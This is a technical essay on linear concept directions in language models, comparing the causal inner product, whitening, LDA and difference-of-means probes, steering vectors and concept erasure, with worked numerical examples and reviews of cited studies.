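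Park and colleagues then computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of concepts. Most were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish. They suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have different ones.

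The Euclidean inner product did surprisingly well on the same model, because most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it too. Park and colleagues identify two failures. The contrast between common and rare words had a high Euclidean inner product with many concepts it should be independent of. English-to-French had a low Euclidean inner product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, although all three involve French. If three languages were equally far apart, the steps from the first to the second and from the second to the third would have a cosine of −0.5, so a value near zero is too small in magnitude. The causal inner product gave values of high magnitude for both language pairs.

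The difference was much larger in Gemma-2B, where the Euclidean inner product didn't reflect the meanings of the concepts but the causal one still did. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to compute logits. For LLaMA-2, they suggest that initialisation or training may favour unembeddings with a nearly equal spread in all directions. Nguyen and Leng provide some evidence for this. They found that in the 7B and 13B chat versions of LLaMA-2, the singular values of the centred unembedding matrix lie in a narrow range, at least between the 1st and 99th percentiles. Cov(γ) is then close to a multiple of the identity, so the two inner products nearly agree and LLaMA-2 is a poor model for telling them apart.

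Park and colleagues also used γ_W as a probe. The French-to-Spanish direction separated contexts from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. This supports using unembedding directions as probe weights, but it doesn't test the inner product, because the score γ_W·λ doesn't involve M.

For steering, they took 15 contexts that LLaMA-2 would continue with "king", such as "Long live the", and added a multiple α of the concept direction λ_W to the final activation. The gender direction raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "King" against "king". The capitalisation direction raised the log-odds of "King" against "king" without changing those of "queen" against "king". The French-to-Spanish direction changed neither.

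These plots add less evidence than they appear to. Adding αλ_W changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by αλ_W·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is linear in α and doesn't depend on the context, so all 15 contexts must give the same shift. The experiment therefore tests only whether Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W is orthogonal to the differences between particular words, which is nearly what the inner products between concepts already measured.

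A further check in the paper has a similar problem. Park and colleagues verify that, over the vocabulary, the scores λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated for gender and English-to-French, and correlated for two related verb concepts. But once M is Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance of these scores is

γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z,

which is the causal inner product again. Neither check provides independent evidence for the random-token assumption.

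The effect of steering on the whole vocabulary is more informative, because thousands of other words could have overtaken the intended one. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest intervention made "woman" the most likely word, followed by "queen". "Woman" fits the concept, though it isn't the exact counterpart of "king".

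### Whether orthogonality is evidence

The main evidence for the causal inner product is that separable concepts are nearly orthogonal under it. Whitening would produce much of this near-orthogonality even for arbitrary directions. The cosine between the difference vectors of two random word pairs is typically about 1/√r in magnitude, where r = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the effective dimensionality of the covariance and λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Whitening makes the eigenvalues equal, which raises r to its maximum, the dimension d of the space. With d = 4,096 and r = 100 before whitening, the typical cosine falls from 0.1 to 0.016, whether or not the words express separable concepts.

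A 2025 critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, makes the same objection on empirical grounds. It examines the original paper and a follow-up by Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). The follow-up represents a concept without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, as a vector with a definite length, and a set of categories as a polytope with one corner per category. Its tests cover more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The critique concludes that the reported orthogonality and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including places where they shouldn't.

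In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) computed causal inner products for all 28 pairs of eight European languages, along with three other concepts, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts that didn't share a language were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues note that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this result by itself, so they concentrate on the exceptions, which tend to follow known similarities between languages. Whitening alone wouldn't be expected to give related languages larger values than unrelated ones.

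This is better evidence that the unembeddings contain linguistic structure, but it doesn't show that the causal inner product is needed to find it. Marinov and colleagues state that the covariance adjustment reduces the overlap between languages, yet their heatmaps show only adjusted values, with no Euclidean ones for comparison. They also report that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, but any four points do unless they lie in a plane, so this is weak evidence. The distances between the corners are more informative, and are shorter for more closely related languages.

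In their steering experiments, adding λ_W shifted the log-odds in the direction expected from the algebra, but it gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

Word co-occurrence is a possible simpler explanation for the hierarchical results. In the follow-up by Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch, the vector for "bird" should equal the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal part that distinguishes birds from other animals, because steering from bird to fish shouldn't change the probability that the text is about an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, obtain nearly the same geometry without this requirement.

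Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, tend to co-occur more often. In their fit for a small tree of organisms, the co-occurrence measure falls by about 70% with each step along the tree. Word2vec, an older method of learning word vectors, depends only on co-occurrence statistics, so its geometry is predictable. They prove that the strongest principal components separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones separate finer branches, such as birds from fish.

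To test this, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting word. The leading components of both the word2vec vectors and the Gemma 2B unembeddings matched the predictions much better than when the words were shuffled. Vectors built from the co-occurrence formula alone also had the nearly orthogonal parent and child components that the follow-up reported for language models.

Nava and Wyart's main analysis of Gemma uses unembeddings whitened by Cov(γ), but they report similar conclusions without whitening, so this kind of structure is no reason to prefer the causal inner product. Their result also doesn't contradict the finding that Euclidean angles fail on Gemma-2B, because the two tests measure different things. They looked at the leading components within small groups of related words, and a distortion that affects all the words in a group similarly may leave those components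 in the same order.

### Whether the choice changes practical results

The eigenvectors of Cov(γ) are directions in which the vocabulary is spread, and the eigenvalues measure how much it is spread along each one. If the causal inner product reflects the structure of concepts, its eigenvectors should matter. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this in *Concepts Whisper* by replacing the eigenvectors with random ones and keeping the eigenvalues.

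The task was to transfer concept directions from one language to another. The plain method uses the rotation that best maps the source language's vectors onto the target's. The causal version multiplies the source vectors by the inverse square root of the source language's unembedding covariance, applies a rotation, and then multiplies by the square root of the target language's covariance. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the causal version beat the plain one in 50.3% of comparisons, and a version with random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%. This difference was not significant (p = 0.95), and leaving out the one pair that included English didn't change the conclusion.

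This is the most direct evidence against the causal inner product, but it covers only this task. A win rate of about 50% means neither version improved on a plain rotation, so the experiment can't show whether the eigenvectors matter on a task where whitening helps. Acharya and colleagues also add 0.1 times the identity to the covariance, which brings the causal version closer to the plain one. How much closer depends on the size of the eigenvalues.

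Acharya and colleagues may also have tested the wrong transformation. They used the inverse square root, which Park and colleagues derive for unembedding vectors. The concept directions that Acharya and colleagues study in the rest of their paper are differences between activations, for which the derived transformation is the square root itself. If they transferred directions of that kind, the test provides little evidence for or against the theory.

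Acharya and colleagues also report a finding that fits the theory fairly well. They measured where concept directions lie relative to the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance. In the four models they checked, differences between unembedding vectors were concentrated in the high-variance directions. Activation differences were concentrated in the low-variance directions, and in 13 of 17 models they were more concentrated there than random directions were. They interpret this as the model moving meaning into lower-variance directions as it processes a text.

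The formula λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W predicts this kind of shift, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks high-variance components and enlarges the others. In the four-word example, 72% of the squared length of the gender direction (1, 0) lies along the high-variance eigenvector, compared with 5% for the steering direction (1, −1). The agreement is only qualitative, and a stronger test would compare Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W with the measured activation difference for each concept.

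Nguyen and Leng compared the identity and the whitening choice directly. Park and colleagues' method needs pairs of single words, and Nguyen and Leng object that truthfulness has none: no one token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They instead take activation differences λ̃_i between contrasting prompts and assume that, after a transformation Ψ and rescaling to length 1, these differences scatter around the concept's direction. Maximum likelihood then gives the estimate

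Σᵢ λ̃_i / ‖Ψλ̃_i‖,

where Σᵢ denotes a sum over the prompt pairs. They tried Ψ = I and Ψ = Cov(γ)^(1/2) on LLaMA-2 chat models, with six question-and-answer examples for truthfulness and between 20 and 1,000 pairs of scenarios for utility. Both choices gave very similar directions, which were also close to the plain difference of means.

They attribute the similarity of the two choices to the narrow range of singular values in LLaMA-2. Another reason to expect it is that Ψ appears only in the formula's denominator, so it changes how much each pair of prompts counts and never rotates a difference. If the differences all point roughly the same way, any set of positive weights gives nearly the same sum, even when Cov(γ) is far from the identity. Multiplying the result by Cov(γ) to obtain probe weights could make a large difference, but this comparison doesn't include that step. Their benchmark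 results don't help in choosing between the two either, because they compare the new method with principal component analysis. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the average accuracies were 62.3% and 60.7%, respectively.

### What a probe would need

The derivation applies only to the final activation. Park and colleagues state that they don't address the earlier layers, which most probes use. Cov(γ) describes the spread of output tokens and contains no information about how activations vary at the layer a probe uses.

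Using Cov(γ) at a middle layer requires an argument about the later layers. Suppose a small change ε at layer 15 changes the final activation by approximately Jε, where J is a d × d matrix summarising the effect of the later blocks. The log-odds of the concept then change in proportion to γ_WᵀJε, so the right weight vector at layer 15 is Jᵀγ_W, and the matching inner product on activations is JᵀCov(γ)J. Using Cov(γ) is justified if J is close to a multiple of the identity. There is some reason to expect a resemblance, because each block adds its output to the residual stream. But J also includes the later blocks' responses to the change, and it varies with context.

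Existing measurements don't settle how good the approximation is. Nguyen and Leng apply the output covariance at every layer, but their formula is insensitive to it. Acharya and colleagues report that concept directions in the middle layers also lie towards the low-variance end of the unembedding covariance. Their score, which is negative when directions lie towards that end, averages about −0.30 near the middle of the network. Random directions score between −0.16 and −0.28 depending on the model, so much of the −0.30 is unrelated to concepts.

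Concepts that people want to monitor, such as deception, may have no suitable word pairs from which to estimate γ_W, so the weights would have to come from activations. At the final layer, the causal inner product turns a difference of means δ into the weights Cov(γ)δ. Whitening by the total covariance of the activations, Σ_tot, gives Σ_tot⁻¹δ instead. The two weight vectors point in the same direction if Σ_tot is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹. Under the theory's assumptions, with D = I, this would hold if the concepts in the basis varied across contexts independently and by equal amounts. In real text, some concepts vary much more than others, and many are correlated. These patterns affect Σ_tot but not Cov(γ), which depends only on the vocabulary.

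## Choosing between a direction that reads a concept and one that changes it

The purpose of a probe's direction greatly narrows the choice of inner product at a middle layer, where neither the model's outputs nor its vocabulary determines it. A direction for detecting a concept should not respond to anything else that varies in the activations, while one for changing the concept should leave everything else unchanged. These requirements generally call for different vectors, even with perfect labels and unlimited data.

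### Filters and patterns

The distinction comes from neuroimaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two uses of such recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon removing brain tissue needs to know where a brain function originates. The designer of a brain-computer interface for paralysed patients needs to extract a mental state accurately, wherever it comes from. A classifier's weights are suited to extracting the mental state, but they can mislead a surgeon about where a function originates.

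Suppose channel 1 records a signal of interest s plus a heartbeat d, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) then recover the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Both weights have the same magnitude, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) call a variable like channel 2 a suppressor, meaning that it affects the prediction but is statistically independent of the target. In their example, a model that predicts epilepsy from one brain region also uses a noise measurement from an unaffected region. Someone who used the model's weights to locate the disease would wrongly include the unaffected region.

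Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) an extraction filter because it extracts the signal from the data, and (1, 0) an activation pattern because it gives the signal's strength in each channel. They prove that every set of filters has exactly one matching set of patterns if the part of the data that the patterns don't explain is uncorrelated with the extracted signals. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σ_tot w, the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the activation x and the score w·x. It therefore describes how the whole activation tends to change as the score rises.

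The covariance converts between a filter, which is a weight vector, and a pattern, which is a displacement. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because the raw filter also puts weight on sources used only to cancel correlated noise.

### A worked example

Suppose that going from the negative to the positive class moves a two-dimensional activation by (1, 0). An unrelated feature, say the formality of the text, adds f·(1, 1), where f has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.1. The within-class covariance is

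Σ = (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + 0.1 I,

which has rows (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1).

Formality has the same average in both classes, so δ = (1, 0). The inverse of Σ has rows (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1), both divided by 0.21, so the LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1.1, −1). Its cosine with δ is 1.1/√2.21 ≈ 0.74, so the two directions are about 42 degrees apart. The second coordinate gets a large weight because it measures formality and acts as a suppressor, cancelling variation in formality from the first coordinate.

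Multiplying the LDA weights by the covariance gives

Σ(1.1, −1) = (1.21 − 1, 1.1 − 1.1) = (0.21, 0),

which points along (1, 0) again. With equally large classes, Σ_tot gives (0.485, 0), the same direction.

This conversion recovers δ for any LDA probe, since Σ times Σ⁻¹δ is δ. For other weights, it returns the direction associated with whatever the score measures. For example, the difference-of-means probe has weights (1, 0), and its score mixes the concept with formality. Multiplying those weights by Σ_tot gives (1.35, 1), a mixture of the two directions. Haufe and colleagues point out that a pattern's correctness depends on the correctness of the filter used to compute it. The conversion is for classifier weights, so someone who already has δ should not apply it.

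### Reading and steering

The difference-of-means score rises by 1 with the concept and by 1 for each unit of formality. The LDA score rises by 1.1 with the concept and by 0.1 for each unit of formality. The difference of means has an SNR of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.75, while LDA has an SNR of 2.29 and an AUROC of 0.95.

As Haufe and colleagues explain, a filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else. Weights along the pattern amplify the signal most, but suppressing the strongest disturbances requires rotating the weights away from the pattern so that they are closer to orthogonal to those disturbances. LDA balances these two goals. The weights (1, −1) would cancel formality completely, but they let through slightly more independent noise per unit of signal than LDA does, and their SNR is 2.24.

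For steering, the important thing is what the added vector contains. Adding δ moves the concept and nothing else. The filter can be written as

(1.1, −1) = 2.1·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1),

so adding it raises the concept by 2.1 units and lowers formality by 1. For each unit of the concept, formality falls by almost half a standard deviation. A test that measured only the concept would miss this side effect, and the filter would appear to work.

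The same error can affect a test of whether a model uses a concept. Suppose a later part of the network computes r·x with r = (0, 1). Changing the concept has no effect on this output, because r·δ = 0. But an experimenter who mistook the filter (1.1, −1) for the concept's direction would compute r·(1.1, −1) = −1 and conclude that the concept lowers the output. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive that a linear output is independent of the concept exactly when its weights are orthogonal to the pattern. Orthogonality to the filter doesn't guarantee this.

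In the causal inner product, the unembedding direction γ_W acts as a filter and the steering direction λ_W as a pattern. Fel and colleagues find the same pair in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. The filter is the set of encoder weights that compute a feature's strength, and the pattern is the decoder vector that adds the feature to the reconstructed activation. They recommend the encoder weights for detecting a concept and the decoder vector for specifying how a model may use it.

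### Erasing a concept with both

Erasing a concept means transforming the activations so that no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds for every convex loss if and only if the classes have the same mean.

One half of the proof shows that if the loss is convex and the class means are equal, no linear predictor does better than the best constant. Because the loss is convex, replacing every prediction in a class with the class's average prediction can't increase the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean, so equal means give every class the same constant prediction.

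Erasure must therefore remove δ, and projecting out the filter doesn't do this. In the example, removing the component of every activation along (1.1, −1) only shrinks the difference between the class means from (1, 0) to about (0.45, 0.50). The detector that uses this filter no longer works, but a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63.

Projecting out δ does equalise the means. It sets the first coordinate to zero, which also deletes the contribution of formality to that coordinate. LEACE instead subtracts along the pattern only the amount that the filter attributes to the concept. With μ as the overall mean, its formula for two classes is

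r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = Σ_tot⁻¹δ.

Belrose and colleagues also describe this operation as whitening the data, projecting out the whitened concept direction and then undoing the whitening. In the example, with μ = 0, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.91x₂, x₂). It replaces the first coordinate with a prediction from the second, which preserves most of the information about formality in both coordinates. The mean squared change to the activations is 0.44, compared with 1.35 for the orthogonal projection.

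LEACE makes the smallest possible change to x under every inner product. The part of x that a linear erasure removes must have the same covariance with the label as x does, or some of the concept would remain. Along any direction u, the removed part is therefore a linear score with a fixed covariance with the label. Among scores with that covariance, a multiple of the filter's score has the smallest variance, because the filter's score has the highest correlation with the label. LEACE removes the filter's score times δ, which is such a multiple along every u. The best linear eraser is therefore the same for every M, although the choice of M matters a great deal for a difference-of-means probe.

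Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies. After it removed gender, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an earlier method that also equalises the class means but doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so that adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

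The guarantee covers a linear probe's loss but not how well its scores rank examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the group means are equal. For example, if every negative example scores 0, and positive examples score 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, both means are 0. Yet a random positive example outscores a random negative one 90% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.9. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, equal means give an AUROC of 0.5. Nonlinear probes may also find the concept.

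### Evidence from vision models

In real networks, the true direction of a concept is usually unknown. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) therefore used images in which they could add or remove a concept. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed the parts of synthetic birds. They then used the difference in activation between two versions of the same image as the true direction.

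One study compared a pattern, which for two classes is the difference of means, with the weights of a support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between the classes. The pattern had a higher cosine with the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The classifier weights separated the classes better, as expected from theory. Rescaling the features brought the weights closer to the true direction, but never as close as the pattern.

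The alignment result is partly built into the method. If the concept is the only systematic difference between the images that have it and those that don't, the difference of means converges to the average difference between paired images, which is nearly how Pahde and colleagues define the true direction. Tests that use the direction for a task are more informative.

One of these tests used bird classes that each had a single defining part, such as a particular wing, with all other parts chosen at random. A correct test should find that the network relies on the defining part. Patterns got the maximum score on all three networks. Weights from four kinds of linear classifier also got the maximum score on ResNet18, but scored lower on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

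In another test, Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to rely less on timestamps by penalising their use of the concept's direction. Before retraining, an attribution method assigned 62% of VGG16's relevance to the timestamp region. This share fell to 26% when the penalty used the pattern as the direction, but only to between 54% and 60% when it used classifier weights.

The advantage was less consistent on other networks. For ResNet18, the pattern raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for the classifier weights, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression weights did better than the pattern (74% against 67%). Patterns are therefore usually, but not always, the better choice for changing what a network uses. Pahde and colleagues suggest that filters may be preferable for detecting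 whether a concept is present.

### Evidence from 150 language-model probes

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how far apart the two directions are in language models. They recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step, then inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each activation by whether inserting it led to the correct answer. They then fitted 150 logistic regression probes with an ℓ2 penalty, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and three in Qwen 2.5 7B.

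For each probe, they multiplied the weights by the covariance of the activations to get the pattern. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models. For least squares or LDA, the two would be parallel by definition. They don't have to be for penalised logistic regression, the most common type of probe, so the result shows that the conversion works there too. It doesn't show that the model's later layers use this direction.

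The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. At these values, only 9% and 5% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the pattern, so adding the weight vector to the activations would mostly move them in other directions. The weights and the pattern can differ more in practice than in the worked example, where their cosine is 0.74.

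The weights also depended more on the choice of training questions than the pattern or the difference of means did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between those two was 0.82 for LLaMA's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, but 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference of means. This instability is too small to explain the gap between the weights and the pattern, so the gap comes mainly from the shape of the data and the penalty. The instability is one reason Mehrafarin and Konstas build their steering directions from means.

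### A scale from least squares to principal components

Filters and patterns are two points on a longer scale. For a unit vector v, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between the score v·x and the label, and let V(v) be the total variance of the score. Continuum regression, a method from 1990 that Fel and colleagues apply to concept directions, looks for the v that maximises

R²(v) V(v)^γ,

where the number γ ≥ 0 sets the importance of variance.

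At γ = 0, only the correlation matters, and the solution is the least-squares probe, which for two classes points along the LDA direction. At γ = 1, the solution is the difference of means, δ. For example, when the classes are the same size, R²(v) equals (v·δ)²/(4V(v)), so R²V is (v·δ)²/4, which is largest when v points along δ. As γ grows toward infinity, the labels stop mattering and v approaches the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

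In the two-dimensional example, this path starts at the LDA direction, 42 degrees to one side of δ, passes through δ at γ = 1, and ends at the principal component, 41 degrees to the other side. The difference of means is thus a compromise between predicting the label and following the variance, even though its formula doesn't include the variance.

Fel and colleagues tested directions along this scale on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. They estimated a background direction for each γ, trained bird classifiers with a penalty for relying on it, and measured accuracy on the group of images where the classifier did worst. At the Fisher end, γ = 0, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, lower than with a logistic regression direction. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, stayed roughly level between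 1 and 2, and then fell as the direction turned towards the principal component.

These percentages measure how well a penalty along each direction corrected the bird classifiers, not how well the direction detected the background. Fel and colleagues suggest that the Fisher direction puts the penalty on coordinates with little variance, so the classifier can still use the background through coordinates with more variance. That fits the results, but errors in estimating the inverse covariance could also have worsened results at the Fisher end of the range. The range where results stayed level suggests that the exact pattern isn't essential. For the nonlinear classifier, γ = 1.5 scored about 1.5 points higher than the difference of means.

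### When the unrelated feature varies in deployment

These results favour the difference of means for changing or restricting what a model does, but a monitor needs a direction that reads the concept. Suppose the two probes from the worked example monitor new text. The difference of means gives a harmless input with formality f = 2 a score of 2, twice the score of an input that has the concept and average formality. LDA gives the same two inputs 0.2 and 1.1. A better estimate of δ wouldn't help, because the estimate in the example is already exact. The error comes from variation in formality, which only the LDA filter cancels.

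The benefit depends on how much the unrelated feature varies in deployment. The table gives each probe's error rate in the example, assuming that the threshold is halfway between the class means, the scores are normally distributed, and only the variance of formality changes after training.

| Variance of formality in deployment | Difference of means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 12% |
| 1 (as in training) | 32% | 13% |
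| 4 | 40% | 14% |

If formality no longer varies, the second coordinate contains only noise, and subtracting it makes the LDA probe worse than the difference of means. If formality varies at least as much as in training, the LDA probe is far better.

The covariance should therefore reflect the variation the monitor will encounter. Labelled examples often come from a narrow set of prompts in which style, topic and length hardly change, so their covariance gives the filter little information about those features. Since Σ_tot needs no labels, a developer can estimate it from ordinary deployment traffic and combine it with a δ from labelled examples, provided that the concept moves activations the same way in both.

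### When the difference of means is confounded

So far, formality has had the same average in both classes. Fel and colleagues explicitly make this kind of assumption, requiring that the concept vary independently of the other features in the data used to estimate the direction. If it doesn't, the difference of means is no longer the concept's pattern.

Suppose the positive examples are also more formal, by 0.5 on average. Then δ = (1, 0) + 0.5·(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), and steering along δ raises formality by half a unit for each unit of the concept. Converting the LDA weights into a pattern doesn't remove this confound, because multiplying Σ⁻¹δ by Σ gives δ again.

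As a probe, this δ responds more strongly to formality (2 per unit) than to the concept (1.5 per unit). The LDA weights become proportional to (1.15, −0.95) and respond by 0.2 to formality and 1.15 to the concept. The confound affects the LDA weights less because formality varies widely within each class, so whitening reduces its influence. If the confounded feature lay in a direction with little within-class variance, whitening would magnify its influence instead.

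The remedy is to change the data. In a balanced set, formal and informal texts are equally common in both classes, so formality cancels in δ. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept can also cancel it, even when the concept and formality always occur together in the model's training data. With an existing unbalanced set, one can compute the difference of means separately for formal and informal texts and average the two. This is impossible if every positive example is formal and every negative one informal, because the labels then can't distinguish the concept from formality. Balancing also requires someone to think of formality beforehand, since one can't tell from δ alone which features it mixes.

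## How whitening and LDA change the direction a probe finds

Suppose a developer knows the class means and the covariance exactly, so there is no estimation error. Let the difference between the class means be δ = (3, 1), and let the covariance Σ be diagonal with variances 9 and 1. The standard deviations are then 3 and 1, so each coordinate separates the class means by one standard deviation, and the two coordinates are equally good detectors.

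The difference-of-means probe still gives the first coordinate three times the weight of the second. The LDA weights, Σ⁻¹δ = (1/3, 1), give the second coordinate three times the weight of the first. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The difference of means has an SNR of 10/√82, or 1.10, and an AUROC of about 0.78. LDA has an SNR of √2, or 1.41, and an AUROC of about 0.84.

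### Carrying a direction back from whitened coordinates

Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which turns δ into (1, 1). A difference-of-means probe on the whitened data therefore computes z₁ + z₂ = x₁/3 + x₂. Its weights on raw activations are (1/3, 1), which are the LDA weights. The match with LDA holds for any δ and Σ, because whitening is equivalent to using the inner product with matrix M = Σ⁻¹ on the raw activations.

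For steering, (1, 1) is a displacement, and undoing the whitening multiplies its first coordinate by 3, which gives back δ = (3, 1). Whitening therefore has no effect on a difference-of-means steering vector. Converting back to raw coordinates means multiplying weights by Σ^(−1/2) but displacements by Σ^(1/2).

Mixing up the two rules can go unnoticed because each mistake gives a vector that seems to work. Someone who applies the displacement rule to the probe gets (3, 1) back and may conclude that whitening makes no difference. Someone who applies the whitened vector (1, 1) to raw activations gets an SNR of 1.26, which is higher than the difference of means gives but lower than LDA gives. Marks and Tegmark describe LDA as projecting onto the difference of means after whitening. Their formula whitens both the data and δ, and whitening only the data would produce the (1, 1) probe.

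Steering with the LDA weights is the reverse mistake. Adding (1/3, 1) moves an activation by 0.11 standard deviations in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, whereas adding δ moves it by 1 in both.

You can check a probe's converted weights by comparing the difference between two activations' scores before and after the conversion. Using a difference removes any constant that comes from centring. If the activations differ by (3, 1), the whitened probe's scores differ by 2. The weights (1/3, 1) pass the check because they also give 2, whereas (1, 1) gives 4 and (3, 1) gives 10.

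The distinction also affects comparisons between concepts. Suppose a second concept has the difference of means (3, −1) and the same Σ. The raw cosine between the two differences is 0.8. After whitening, the differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The LDA weights are (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), whose cosine is −0.8. The whitened cosine of 0 best describes how the probes relate, because their scores are uncorrelated within a class.

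*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found a change of this kind in real activations. It estimates a plane in activation space for each of the time variables, or timers, that a model tracks at once. Whitening the within-class scatter before estimating the planes increased the angle between them to the range the paper observed for unrelated subspaces, and made one timer harder to decode from the other's plane.

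Much of the overlap between the raw planes came from one direction that had 5.1 times the variance of a random direction. Removing it increased the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8 to 78.3 degrees. But this direction also accounted for about 47% of the above-chance accuracy for one of the timers, so the overlap was more than shared noise. The whitened angle compares the concepts relative to the variation around them, while the raw angle compares how far and in which direction the activations move, so the whitened angle is not automatically the truer one.

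### Within-class and total covariance

Whitening by the total covariance gives a probe the same direction as whitening by Σ. If a share p of the examples is positive, then

Σ_tot = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ,

provided Σ pools the classes in proportion to their size. Multiplying the LDA weights by this matrix gives

Σ_tot Σ⁻¹δ = δ + p(1 − p)δ(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = (1 + p(1 − p)S²)δ,

where S² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the square of the highest possible SNR. Multiplying both sides by Σ_tot⁻¹ and rearranging,

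Σ_tot⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / (1 + p(1 − p)S²).

This is a case of the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of the sum of a matrix and a product such as δδᵀ. The two weight vectors point in the same direction but differ in length. In the example, S² is 2, so with classes of equal size the divisor is 1.5 and the weights are (2/9, 2/3).

If both classes have the same covariance, the share of positives affects only the divisor, so the direction is still Σ⁻¹δ even when only 1% of the deployment traffic used to estimate Σ_tot is positive. If the covariances differ, the pooled Σ depends on the class shares, so the direction may change too.

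Lengths can't be compared across the two kinds of whitening. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, prove that for balanced labels of 1 and −1, the best least-squares probe on centred data whitened by Σ_tot is half the difference of means, δ/2. The probe's squared length is the share of the label's variance that a linear probe can explain, which is 1/3 in the example. That share can't exceed 1, so δ can't be longer than 2 after whitening by Σ_tot. After whitening by Σ, the length of δ is the SNR, which has no upper limit.

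### Probes that whitening leaves unchanged

If every activation x becomes Ax, with A invertible, a probe keeps its scores only if its weights w become A^(−T)w. Unpenalised logistic regression passes this test because its likelihood depends on the activations only through the scores. LDA passes because δ becomes Aδ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, which gives the weights

(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = A^(−T)Σ⁻¹δ.

A difference-of-means probe does not generally keep its result under a change of coordinates A, because its weights δ become Aδ. The same is true of assigning each activation to the class with the nearest mean, which is a difference-of-means probe with its threshold halfway between the means. Luthra and colleagues note that this rule keeps its result only if one whitens again or measures distance with the inverse covariance.

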